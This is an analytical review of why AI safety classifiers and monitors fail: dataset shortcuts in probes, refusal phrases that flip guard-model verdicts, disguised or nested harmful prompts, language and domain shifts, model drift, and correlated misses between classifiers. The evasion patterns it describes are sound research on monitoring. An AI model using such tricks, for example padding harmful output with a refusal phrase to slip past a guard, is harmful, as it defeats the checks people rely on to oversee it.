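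The second column is a pooled AUROC over 17 separately trained probes, so differences in their score scales could account for part of the drop. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a Llama probe trained on other examples from the same dataset with one trained without that dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset included in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
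|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The gaps run from 1 to 25 points, though the two columns use different samples from each dataset. All these figures use a threshold of 0.5, which caused some of Fomin's failures. On the BIPIA dataset, the best threshold would have been 0.01, and using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points. On jayavibhav, the best threshold would have raised F1 by less than a point, so the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart there.

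### Why one-sided datasets invite shortcuts

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In these eleven datasets, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. Every Enron email is harmless, for example, so a probe that recognises Enron emails can label all 10,000 of them correctly without detecting malice. The probe also scores well in cross-validation, because the test emails look like Enron emails too.

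If Enron is left out of training, most of the remaining emails come from datasets about injections hidden in emails, so a probe might treat email formatting as a sign of attack. The false-alarm rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, which is consistent with this shortcut, but Fomin did not isolate the cause experimentally. Recognising the source does not help a probe predict the label in a dataset that is half malicious.

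One-sided datasets can't explain the whole gap, though. When Fomin looked only at datasets with both kinds of prompt, excluding BIPIA because 95% of it is malicious, the average gap on the remaining five was still 12.5 points.

### Looking for the dataset inside the probe

Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict, from a model's activations, which dataset each prompt came from. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, while guessing would have given about 5.6%. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each of which ideally represents one recognisable concept.

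The information is therefore there for a safety probe to use. Whether it does use it is a harder question, and Fomin's main tool for answering it is a retention score. Let wⱼ be the weight the probe gives to feature j when it trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight when dataset i is missing. Then

rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. Removing one dataset cuts the weight to 0.06, while removing any other leaves it between 1.8 and 2.1. The feature's retention is 0.06/2.0, or 0.03. Fomin found a similar feature that kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. It had looked like a good sign of an attack because it was active far more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

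Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe were shortcuts, as were 44% in the Gemma probe. These shares depend a good deal on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 14% and 0.7 would give 56%.

A feature can have low retention because it is a true shortcut or because it detects a real sign of attack that only one dataset contains, and the retention score can't distinguish the two. For example, six of the Llama shortcuts trace back to mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts. Those prompts all come with the same standard instructions about guarding a password, so a feature that loses its weight without mosscap might respond to either the instructions or the extraction attempts.

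Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.1 point, probably because other features carry the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

A more informative experiment removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the probe's accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. The effect varied widely, from a 21-point gain on one dataset of email injections to a 34-point loss on InjecAgent, a dataset of injections aimed at AI agents. If signs of harm were separate from signs of source, the probe should have transferred better after the removal. The directions it uses to detect harm seem to overlap partly with those that identify the dataset, so removing the information about source also removes some of the information about harm.

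This may be why the standard remedies failed. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, more gently | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
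| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these remedies exhaustively, and the first result was unstable across training runs. But none came close to closing the gap of eight points or more. Most of them rearrange the same data, and the other sixteen datasets evidently did not contain enough to prepare a probe for the seventeenth.

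### A shortcut that many datasets share

Leaving out a dataset reveals a shortcut only if the other datasets lack it, but some shortcuts come from habits that dataset builders share.

To train guard models that check responses, developers often get harmless examples from a model that refuses harmful requests and harmful examples from a model without safety training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the refusals and their labels in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

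The labels may be correct, since a refusal is normally harmless. But a response can contain refusal phrases and still give harmful help, and a guard model trained on these sets gets almost no examples of this.

Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from a test set and added a short refusal to each without changing the original text. They counted the responses for which at least one of three refusals flipped the guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal.

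| Guard model | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67% of the unmodified responses, so the added refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The refusals hardly affected the two guard models at the bottom of the table. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 extra harmless responses that handle harmful requests in varied ways, such as offering other help or explaining the danger.

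The pattern closely matches the training data, and I think it is the clearest case of a specific flaw in the data reappearing as a specific failure. But the guard models being compared also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would train one base model separately on each kind of data. The shortcut also showed up in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Within a model family, the smaller version was usually more vulnerable, by 6 to 7.5 points on average, which training data alone would not obviously explain.

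Unlike Fomin's dataset marks, this shortcut could be removed fairly cleanly. In each guard model, Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of internal components that carried it. The average flip rate across seven guard models fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the models remained about as good at recognising both harm and genuine refusals.

### New subjects

The same classifier can make opposite errors on different subjects. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained several prompt-injection detectors on the same 27,093 prompts, including a simple model that weighs words and word pairs, and DistilBERT, a small neural text model. It then tested the detectors on four specialised subjects, with 250 injections and 250 harmless texts for each.

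| Subject | DistilBERT, miss rate | DistilBERT, false-alarm rate | Word model, miss rate | Word model, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT misses more than half of the injections in programming and flags a quarter of the harmless legal texts. The legal figure is a rough estimate because it averages five training runs that differed widely. The word model makes the same error on legal text but does far better on programming, even though both detectors learned from the same prompts.

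Fomin's study includes two ready-made detectors, one from ProtectAI and one from Deepset, both fine-tuned from the same base model. ProtectAI's flagged 4% of harmless prompts and only 8% of the injections hidden in other material. Deepset's flagged nearly all of those injections, but also 82% of harmless prompts. Since the detectors share a base model, the difference must come from the training data or the way the developers trained on it.

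Shire and Kim's best detector on ordinary test data, DeBERTa, flagged 48.1% of harmless security prompts written specially for the benchmark and 31.4% of those from public collections. After they added 419 harmless security prompts of the specially written kind to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% on the written prompts but barely changed on the public ones, at 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference.

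The detector seems to have learned what the new training prompts were like, but not the general lesson that people can ask about security innocently. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts from the public collections, which might have fixed that error too. Part of the problem is also how the prompts are worded. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that were worded like instructions and 25% of the others, and wording mattered more than which collection a prompt came from.

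A dataset can also contain traces of the model that wrote it, as seems to have happened with the Mistral judge in BELLS-O. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini rephrase all the harmless prompts in their main training data. Their detectors might therefore have learned to treat that model's style as a sign that a prompt is harmless, but Shire and Kim did not test for this.

### New languages

Training and test data can differ in subject, length and language all at once. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition to detect unsafe reasoning by AI models. The training examples were long and in one language, while the test examples were short and in more than 15. A fine-tuned model had the best validation F1 of those Condrey tried, 0.83, but scored 0.45 on the test. A simple word-based model went from 0.79 to 0.50, so choosing between the two by validation score would have selected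 the one that did worse on the test.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of language by testing 20 models on the same content in different languages. It uses 600 English examples and their translations into seven Southeast Asian languages, which human annotators corrected. The metric is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC needs no threshold. On prompts, AUPRC was on average 5.7 points lower in the translations than in English. Llama Guard 3 1B fell from 90.1 to 81.6, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a judge, fell from 94.9 to 92.3. Results were worst in Tamil and Burmese.

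Changing the subject of the prompts seems to have mattered more than changing the language. Llama Guard 3 8B scored an AUPRC of 93.9 on the general prompts in English, but only 56.7 on English requests for content that violates local norms in Southeast Asia. These scores aren't strictly comparable, since AUPRC depends on the share of harmful examples, and annotators often disagreed about the cultural prompts.

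*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) compared five classifiers in 18 languages and found large differences between languages for all of them. IBM's Granite Guardian 2B labelled a question about burning down an orphanage as harmful in English but safe in five of the nine other languages tested. Vajjala also found innocuous questions labelled as harmful in the test data, such as "Who are the people getting married?", so some of the apparent misses are correct answers. But a bad label carries over into every translation, so it should lower scores in all languages and can't easily explain the differences between them.

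Classifiers' poorer performance in other languages is weaker evidence for the dataset view than it may seem. All five classifiers seem to have had only English training examples, but the Granite models did better across languages than Llama Guard. Vajjala suggests that Granite's base model may be better at other languages. A classifier that fails in Burmese may have learned features specific to its English training data, or its base model may not understand Burmese well.

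### A changed model underneath

A probe depends on the exact model whose activations it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated what might happen if a developer updated the model but kept the old classifier. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a Qwen model's embeddings, which here are activations scaled to a length of 1. Then they froze the classifier and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments:

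z′ = (z + ε) / |z + ε|

where z is the original embedding and each coordinate of ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Without noise, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90. At σ = 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.8, so a developer who monitored confidence alone could easily miss the failure.

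The simulated drift may be unrealistically large. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula implies about 31 degrees for the smaller model. That model's embeddings have 896 coordinates, so noise of 0.02 in each one adds up to a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which is 60% of the embedding's length.

Real updates probably don't resemble independent noise, either, because a change to the model's weights affects similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues also tried moving every embedding in the same direction and report a similar collapse. That is puzzling, because adding the same vector to every embedding shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, should barely change.

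The paper did not test a real model update and lists the size of real drift as an open question, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary update would degrade an existing probe. Retraining the probe after each update is still sensible and takes little compute.

### The same dataset with a different model

The result hardest to reconcile with the dataset view comes from Fomin's own study. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both probes had the same training and test data, so the datasets alone cannot explain the difference.

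Besides the choice of model, detection also depends on which layer and token position a probe reads. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a probe caught 29% of InjecAgent when it read a middle layer and 65% when it read the last one. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, cut detection on one dataset of email injections from 71% to 29%. The same change raised detection on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%.

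The dataset view has to be weakened, because errors depend on how a particular model represents a dataset as well as on the dataset itself. Someone who holds the view could reply that every model had a gap, though in a different place. They could also argue that the all-or-nothing result on InjecAgent is suspicious, because its prompts share an unusual format, with a tool's output placed inside the conversation. If a probe reacts mainly to that format, it will score all the prompts alike and put them on the same side of the threshold. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody could have used it to predict which probe would catch everything and which would catch nothing.

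An uneven profile is not enough to show that a classifier has learned its datasets, either. Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, with no training on any of the 18 datasets, and its profile was still very uneven. It caught 86% of plainly harmful requests, 60% of jailbreaks and 7% of the injections hidden in other material. Its results also depended on the wording of the instructions, much more than Kramár and colleagues found for their judges. With four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

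Fomin acknowledges several limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing. It uses fixed prompts, so a small gap would not mean that a classifier can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The gap also depends on which datasets are in the collection. If two are alike, leaving out only one is too easy a test. When Fomin left out whole categories, accuracy on the two sets of plainly harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the classifier could no longer train on one when tested on the other. If the collection is unlike real traffic, the gap could also be misleadingly large or small.

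The result also comes from small probes, which take minutes to train. Repeating the test on a guard model would mean fine-tuning it again for every dataset left out, which Fomin notes could be prohibitively expensive. A guard model trained on far more varied data might have a smaller gap, but this study doesn't show whether it would.

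## The case that general language ability reduces failures

A probe or a small detector has to learn what harm looks like from its training examples. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud, poisons and hacking, and it can usually infer what someone wants even if the wording is strange. Asking a capable model whether a text is harmful, without any special training, might therefore avoid dataset-specific failures.

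In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argue that AI's "bitter lesson" applies to safety. The lesson is that general methods that gain from more computing power tend to beat methods specialised for one task. The three researchers think it applies because moderation and jailbreak detection are "not a collection of isolated tasks". In their view, a classifier needs one general skill, the ability to tell harmful content from harmless content however someone presents it.

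### The 2025 tests

Their benchmark, BELLS, sorts prompts by severity and by whether the request is direct or disguised. The 990 direct prompts include 330 each that are harmless, borderline and harmful, with 30 harmful prompts for each of 11 categories. For example, a question about treating a snakebite is harmless, and one about where to get Photoshop for free is borderline. Mariaccia and colleagues turned the direct prompts into more than 5,000 disguised ones by altering characters in the text, wrapping the request in a story or role, or having a language model reword it repeatedly. Of the disguised harmful prompts, 3,557 use a story or role and only 60 come from automated rewording.

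They gave six general models a short prompt asking for a 1 if the text was harmful and a 0 if not, and compared them with five products sold or released as safeguards. The overall score is

score = ¼ × (disguised harmful prompts caught) + ¼ × (direct harmful prompts caught) + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A system that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. These are some of the results, all for systems available in early 2025.

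| System | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (judge) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 (judge) | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large (judge) | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.83 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
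| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

The paper's own table has the two detection columns under the wrong headings, as its breakdown by harm category makes clear.

All six judges scored higher than all five products. The best product, NeMo, also relied on a general model, running on GPT-3.5 with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard caught 80% of disguised harmful prompts, such as a bomb question inside a role-play, but almost none of the direct ones, so it was probably reacting to the disguise.

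The judges also did better in most harm categories. All six caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard caught 63% and LLM Guard none. But the judges did badly on "expert advice", catching between 3% and 30%. Lakera Guard caught 43% and Llama Guard 4, which Mariaccia and colleagues tested only on direct requests, caught 47%. Perhaps those requests did not meet the judges' standard for harm.

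The comparison was somewhat unfair to the products, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are made to detect jailbreaks and injections, not plain harmful questions. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to deal with everything people send. They also left out several leading guard models, such as IBM's Granite Guardian. GPT-4, which came first in the comparison, had also done the initial labelling, though two human experts checked the harmful and borderline prompts.

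They also found that models often answer requests they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. A model's refusals are therefore a poor measure of what it can detect, and separately asking the same model whether a request is harmful could add protection.

### Plain requests: a tie

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, which built the first benchmark, followed it in 2026 with BELLS-O. The new benchmark covers 33 systems, including the guard models missing from the first. Waibl and colleagues conclude from it that "the bitter lesson is not that obvious."

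On plain content moderation, the leading systems of both kinds caught about 93% to 96% of harmful texts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful prompts, and the best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%. Waibl and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs on which two systems disagree. Qwen3Guard caught 40 harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Because Waibl and colleagues made ten such comparisons, they required a probability below 0.5%, so they treat the two as level. The systems may still differ, but 1,100 harmful prompts are too few to show it.

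Among the judges, the stronger general model was often the worse classifier. Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught 92.9% of harmful prompts, GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74.0%. Part of this difference comes from the wording of the one-line question that all the judges were given. With a longer question, Sonnet's accuracy rose by ten points and GPT-5.2's fell by four to eight, so the wording is worth testing on the specific model being deployed.

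Ministral's success may also partly reflect what Waibl and colleagues call a fingerprint, the trace a model leaves in its text. Its detection rate fell from 97% to 94% when they paraphrased the 380 prompts that another Mistral model had written. That drop is about 33 of the 1,100 prompts, or roughly one in eleven of those paraphrased.

To remove the style, the researchers had trained another model on about 7,000 human-written prompts and machine paraphrases of them, teaching it to turn a paraphrase back into something like the original. The Mistral family then showed no special advantage on the generated prompts, but Claude models may have had one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped select the generated prompts, and its detection rate was 19.6 percentage points higher on them than on the other prompts. The gap was 12.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 for the median system. Haiku may have tended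 to select prompts that Claude models detect easily. A benchmark that uses language models to write or choose its test items can therefore overstate how well related models detect harm.

In a small follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a harmless story about a boy on a bicycle, once after writing about a subject like atomic weapons and once in a fresh conversation. Another copy of the model, asked which story seemed more threatening, picked the one written after such a subject in all ten scenarios. When the earlier subject was bananas, its choices were no better than chance. The effect was weaker on Sonnet 4.6 and fragile in other model families, so the result is only a hint that judges can respond to traces people would not see.

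### Disguised requests and planted instructions

General ability helped more when requests were disguised. Waibl and colleagues ran 14 judges and five dedicated detectors on four jailbreak datasets with about 19,000 prompts. The judges had a higher median detection rate than the detectors on three of the four datasets. Their median false-alarm rate was 14.2%, against 50.4% for the detectors. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts while flagging 15.9% of the harmless ones, and no detector came close to matching both rates.

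The detectors seem to rely on form, as LLM Guard did in 2025. When a harmful question was placed among harmless questions and answers, the median judge caught about 90% of cases and the median detector about 6%. Form also misled the judges, which flagged a median of 44% of harmless requests laid out like configuration files. When harmful requests used one particular visual disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of them, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless requests that used it.

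Two features of the test make the gap look clearer than it is. All the harmless prompts in one dataset wrap the same sentence, and that dataset makes up a third of each system's average false-alarm rate. More importantly, Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main job, so Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the other guard models were never tested on the jailbreak datasets. The result therefore shows that judges beat small jailbreak detectors, but not that they beat a good guard model.

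The detectors caught more prompt injections than the judges did. PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with 14.4%, while the best judge caught 69.2%. Nearly all of this gap comes from one of the two datasets, where PIGuard caught 85% and GPT-5.2 caught 37%. On the other, PIGuard caught 99% and GPT-5.2 caught 96%. Waibl and colleagues point out that they asked the judges about harm, and many injections in the first dataset carry instructions that are not very harmful. A judge may therefore correctly answer "not harmful" and still be counted as missing an injection. A prompt that asks about injections might close much of the gap, but they did not test one.

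### Models that err in opposite directions

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general models and four guard models on about 200 texts from each of seven public datasets, half harmful and half harmless. The general models are small by current standards, but their results show how differently models of similar size can fail.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
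| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The last four rows are guard models, and their figures exclude a dataset of everyday moral judgements that falls outside their purpose. All four flag less harmless text than the general models' average of 33%, though that average would be about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B. Because they flag less, some guard models miss more harmful text. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, and it let through half of the harmful texts. WildGuard did well on both measures, although its training data overlaps with one of the test datasets.

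Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless text, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of it but missed 54% of harmful text. Neither is much use as a judge, but a developer could still prefer OLMo to Qwen2.5-32B, which catches far more harmful text. If 5% of traffic is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.95 × 9.8% + 0.05 × 54.1%, or about 12%, compared with 18% for Qwen.

Some of this lean has nothing to do with understanding harm. The models chose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items in the moral-judgement dataset to missing 2%, and from flagging 3% of the harmless ones to flagging 73%. Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. Swapping the letters changed the direction of error in 4 of the 12 cases, all of them for OLMo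 and Gemma. Rewording the instructions had a smaller effect and kept the direction the same in 11 of the 12.

### Bigger and newer models

If general language ability were the main factor, a larger or newer model should miss less than a smaller or older one from the same family. Waibl and colleagues compared six such pairs of judges on the jailbreak datasets.

| Larger or newer judge | Compared with | Change in harmful prompts caught, in points | Change in false-alarm rate, in points |
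|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

The larger judge raised fewer false alarms in five of the six pairs, but in three of those it also caught fewer harmful prompts. Raising a classifier's threshold would have the same effect. These judges return only a verdict, so nobody can compare them at the same false-alarm rate to check whether the larger one is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Ministral it probably is, because the improvement in false alarms is three times the loss in detection. For GPT-5.4 the loss is slightly bigger than the improvement.

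The smaller gpt-oss model often refused to give a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues left those cases out. Counting those refusals as flags cuts the larger model's advantage from 18.5 points to 11.1, which is still the biggest improvement in the table.

In Hu's data, going from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B cut misses from 26.1% to 8.7% but slightly raised false alarms. Hu treats the larger model's result as only indicative because it came from a single run that mixed two levels of numerical precision. Still, the finding that capability lowers false alarms comes from five pairs of judges on jailbreak data and may not be a general rule.

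Among guard models, size seems to matter even less. In BELLS-O, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of plain harmful prompts, only 2.2 points fewer than the version 13 times larger. Counting Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmless would lower the larger version's detection rate by 12.6 points, so the treatment of that label matters far more than size.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* correlated the share of harmful texts caught with the logarithm of model size for 14 guard models, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, and found a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.48). The paper describes the relation as inverse, but the coefficient is positive, and with 14 models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The models also differ in developer, policy and threshold. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard model caught the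 most harmful texts, 84%, but it also flagged 46% of the texts labelled harmless. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of the harmful texts and flagged 21% of those labelled harmless.

In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89% of the harmful prompts. BELLS-O's harmful prompts are clear harmful requests, while most of the harmful texts in the other benchmark are snippets of web text that Perspective API scored as toxic. Changing the test moved this model's result by 64 points, more than any difference in judge size did, which is roughly what the dataset view would predict.

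### What the general view still explains

The distinction between specialised and general classifiers has become rather blurred. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and WildGuard are all general language models with extra training, and NeMo was GPT-3.5. A tie between such a guard model and a much larger judge doesn't show that general ability is unimportant, because the guard model inherits a good deal of it. More likely, clearly harmful requests are easy enough for a small model to understand, so training it on what to flag helps more than making it bigger.

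The argument from general ability is stronger on unfamiliar material. Judges did far better than form-matching detectors on disguised requests. In Tasawong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's performance also fell much less than Llama Guard 3 1B's when the prompts were translated from English into Southeast Asian languages. Fomin's untrained Llama judge is a counterexample because it missed nearly all hidden injections, though it may have failed partly because the model was fairly small and was asked the wrong question.

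General language ability doesn't determine what should count as harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38% of the self-harm requests in BELLS-O but 89% of the harmful replies to such requests, so it clearly recognises the subject. It may be treating many of the requests as coming from someone who needs help. That policy is defensible, but it counts as a miss under the benchmark's labels. A more capable model could make the same choice for better reasons. Developers change such choices with instructions, examples or fine-tuning, and greater capability alone needn't move a model closer to any particular policy.

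BELLS-O is also limited as evidence against this view. Waibl and colleagues set the judges' reasoning to the minimum because longer reasoning is slower and more expensive. Hu's one comparison suggests that reasoning can matter. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering flagged 17% of harmless text, compared with 85% for the original, and missed 21% of harmful text. The newest judges in BELLS-O, from early 2026, are also no longer the strongest models. The benchmark measures how judges perform when they answer quickly, which is how most developers would have to use them on live traffic.

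### Flat profiles and shared misses

Capable judges also tend to fail more evenly. Qwen2.5-7B's miss rate ranged from 0% to 47% across Hu's seven datasets, while Qwen2.5-32B's ranged from 0% to 18%. Waibl and colleagues count a "blind spot" when a system's detection rate in one harm category is at least 20 points below its overall rate. They found 23 blind spots in specialised systems and seven in judges, which is about twice as many per system for the specialised ones.

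OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's and Llama Guard 4 account for 15 of the 23 blind spots. Microsoft's service caught 90% of hate speech but only 7% of hacking requests. Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, PolyGuard and WildGuard had no blind spots, so a system doesn't have to be a judge to perform evenly across categories.

Two judges with equally flat profiles may still miss the same prompts, and improving the models can make their remaining errors more alike. Suppose 4% of harmful prompts are so ambiguous or doubtfully labelled that every judge misses them, and each judge independently misses 10% of the rest. Each judge's miss rate is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.6%. Both judges miss 5.0% of harmful prompts, which is the miss rate of a stack of two, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.26. If better models cut the independent misses from 10% to 1%, each judge's miss rate falls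 to 5.0%, but the stack's miss rate falls only to 4.0%, and φ rises to 0.80.

The real figures give some reason to take this seriously. Qwen3Guard missed 56 of BELLS-O's 1,100 harmful prompts, and the disagreements Waibl and colleagues report imply that gpt-oss-120b missed 33 of the same ones. If the two systems' errors were independent, they would have shared about four misses. Some of the excess comes from categories that are hard for all the systems, such as hate speech and academic cheating. But these are the two best systems on that test, and they come from different companies. One is a guard model and the other a judge, yet adding the judge would leave more than half of the guard model's misses uncaught.

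## The case that classifiers share causes of failure

Common causes of failure could explain the overlap between Qwen3Guard's misses and gpt-oss-120b's. Separately built classifiers often learn from overlapping data, start from the same base model or take their labels from the same source, and two probes may read the same protected model. Any of these can lead them to miss the same inputs.

### Lessons from redundant software

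Engineers who build critical systems sometimes have two teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions won't contain the same bugs. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, although systems with several versions were still far more reliable on average than a single version.

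Some inputs are hard for everyone, so two teams that never speak can still go wrong in the same place. Littlewood and Strigini set out the mathematics for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses attack x, and Q_A the average of that probability over all the attacks that arrive. If the detectors fail independently on any particular attack, then

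P(both miss) = Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where P(x) is the share of attacks that are of kind x. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, even if nothing connects them except the attacks they face. In some software experiments it was far larger than Q_A · Q_B, so multiplying the two failure rates gave a very poor estimate.

The covariance can also be negative. Keeping two development teams apart can at best produce independence, but choosing a second classifier that is strong where the first is weak can do better. Suppose half of a chatbot's harmful traffic is hate speech and half is about hacking. Classifier A misses 10% of the hate speech and 70% of the hacking requests, while B misses 50% and 10%. Their overall miss rates are 40% and 30%, so independent errors would let 12% of harmful traffic past both. But the better classifier for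 each subject misses only 10% of it, so at most 10% of harmful traffic gets past both. If their errors are independent within each subject, only 6% does.

Shared origins have the opposite effect, because they make θ_A and θ_B more alike than difficulty alone would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI models that write, protect and test software can have in common, including training data, model lineage, vendor and tools. The table adapts the idea to safety classifiers.

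| What classifiers can share | Example | Does switching to another company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | WildGuardMix and GR-Train label nearly every refusal harmless | Often not, since companies use the same public data |
| Base model | PolyGuard, Octopus and Qwen3Guard all descend from Qwen models | Not if both companies fine-tune the same open model |
| Labels | One language model labels the training examples for several classifiers | Not if both companies use that model |
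| Protected model | Two probes read the same activations | No |

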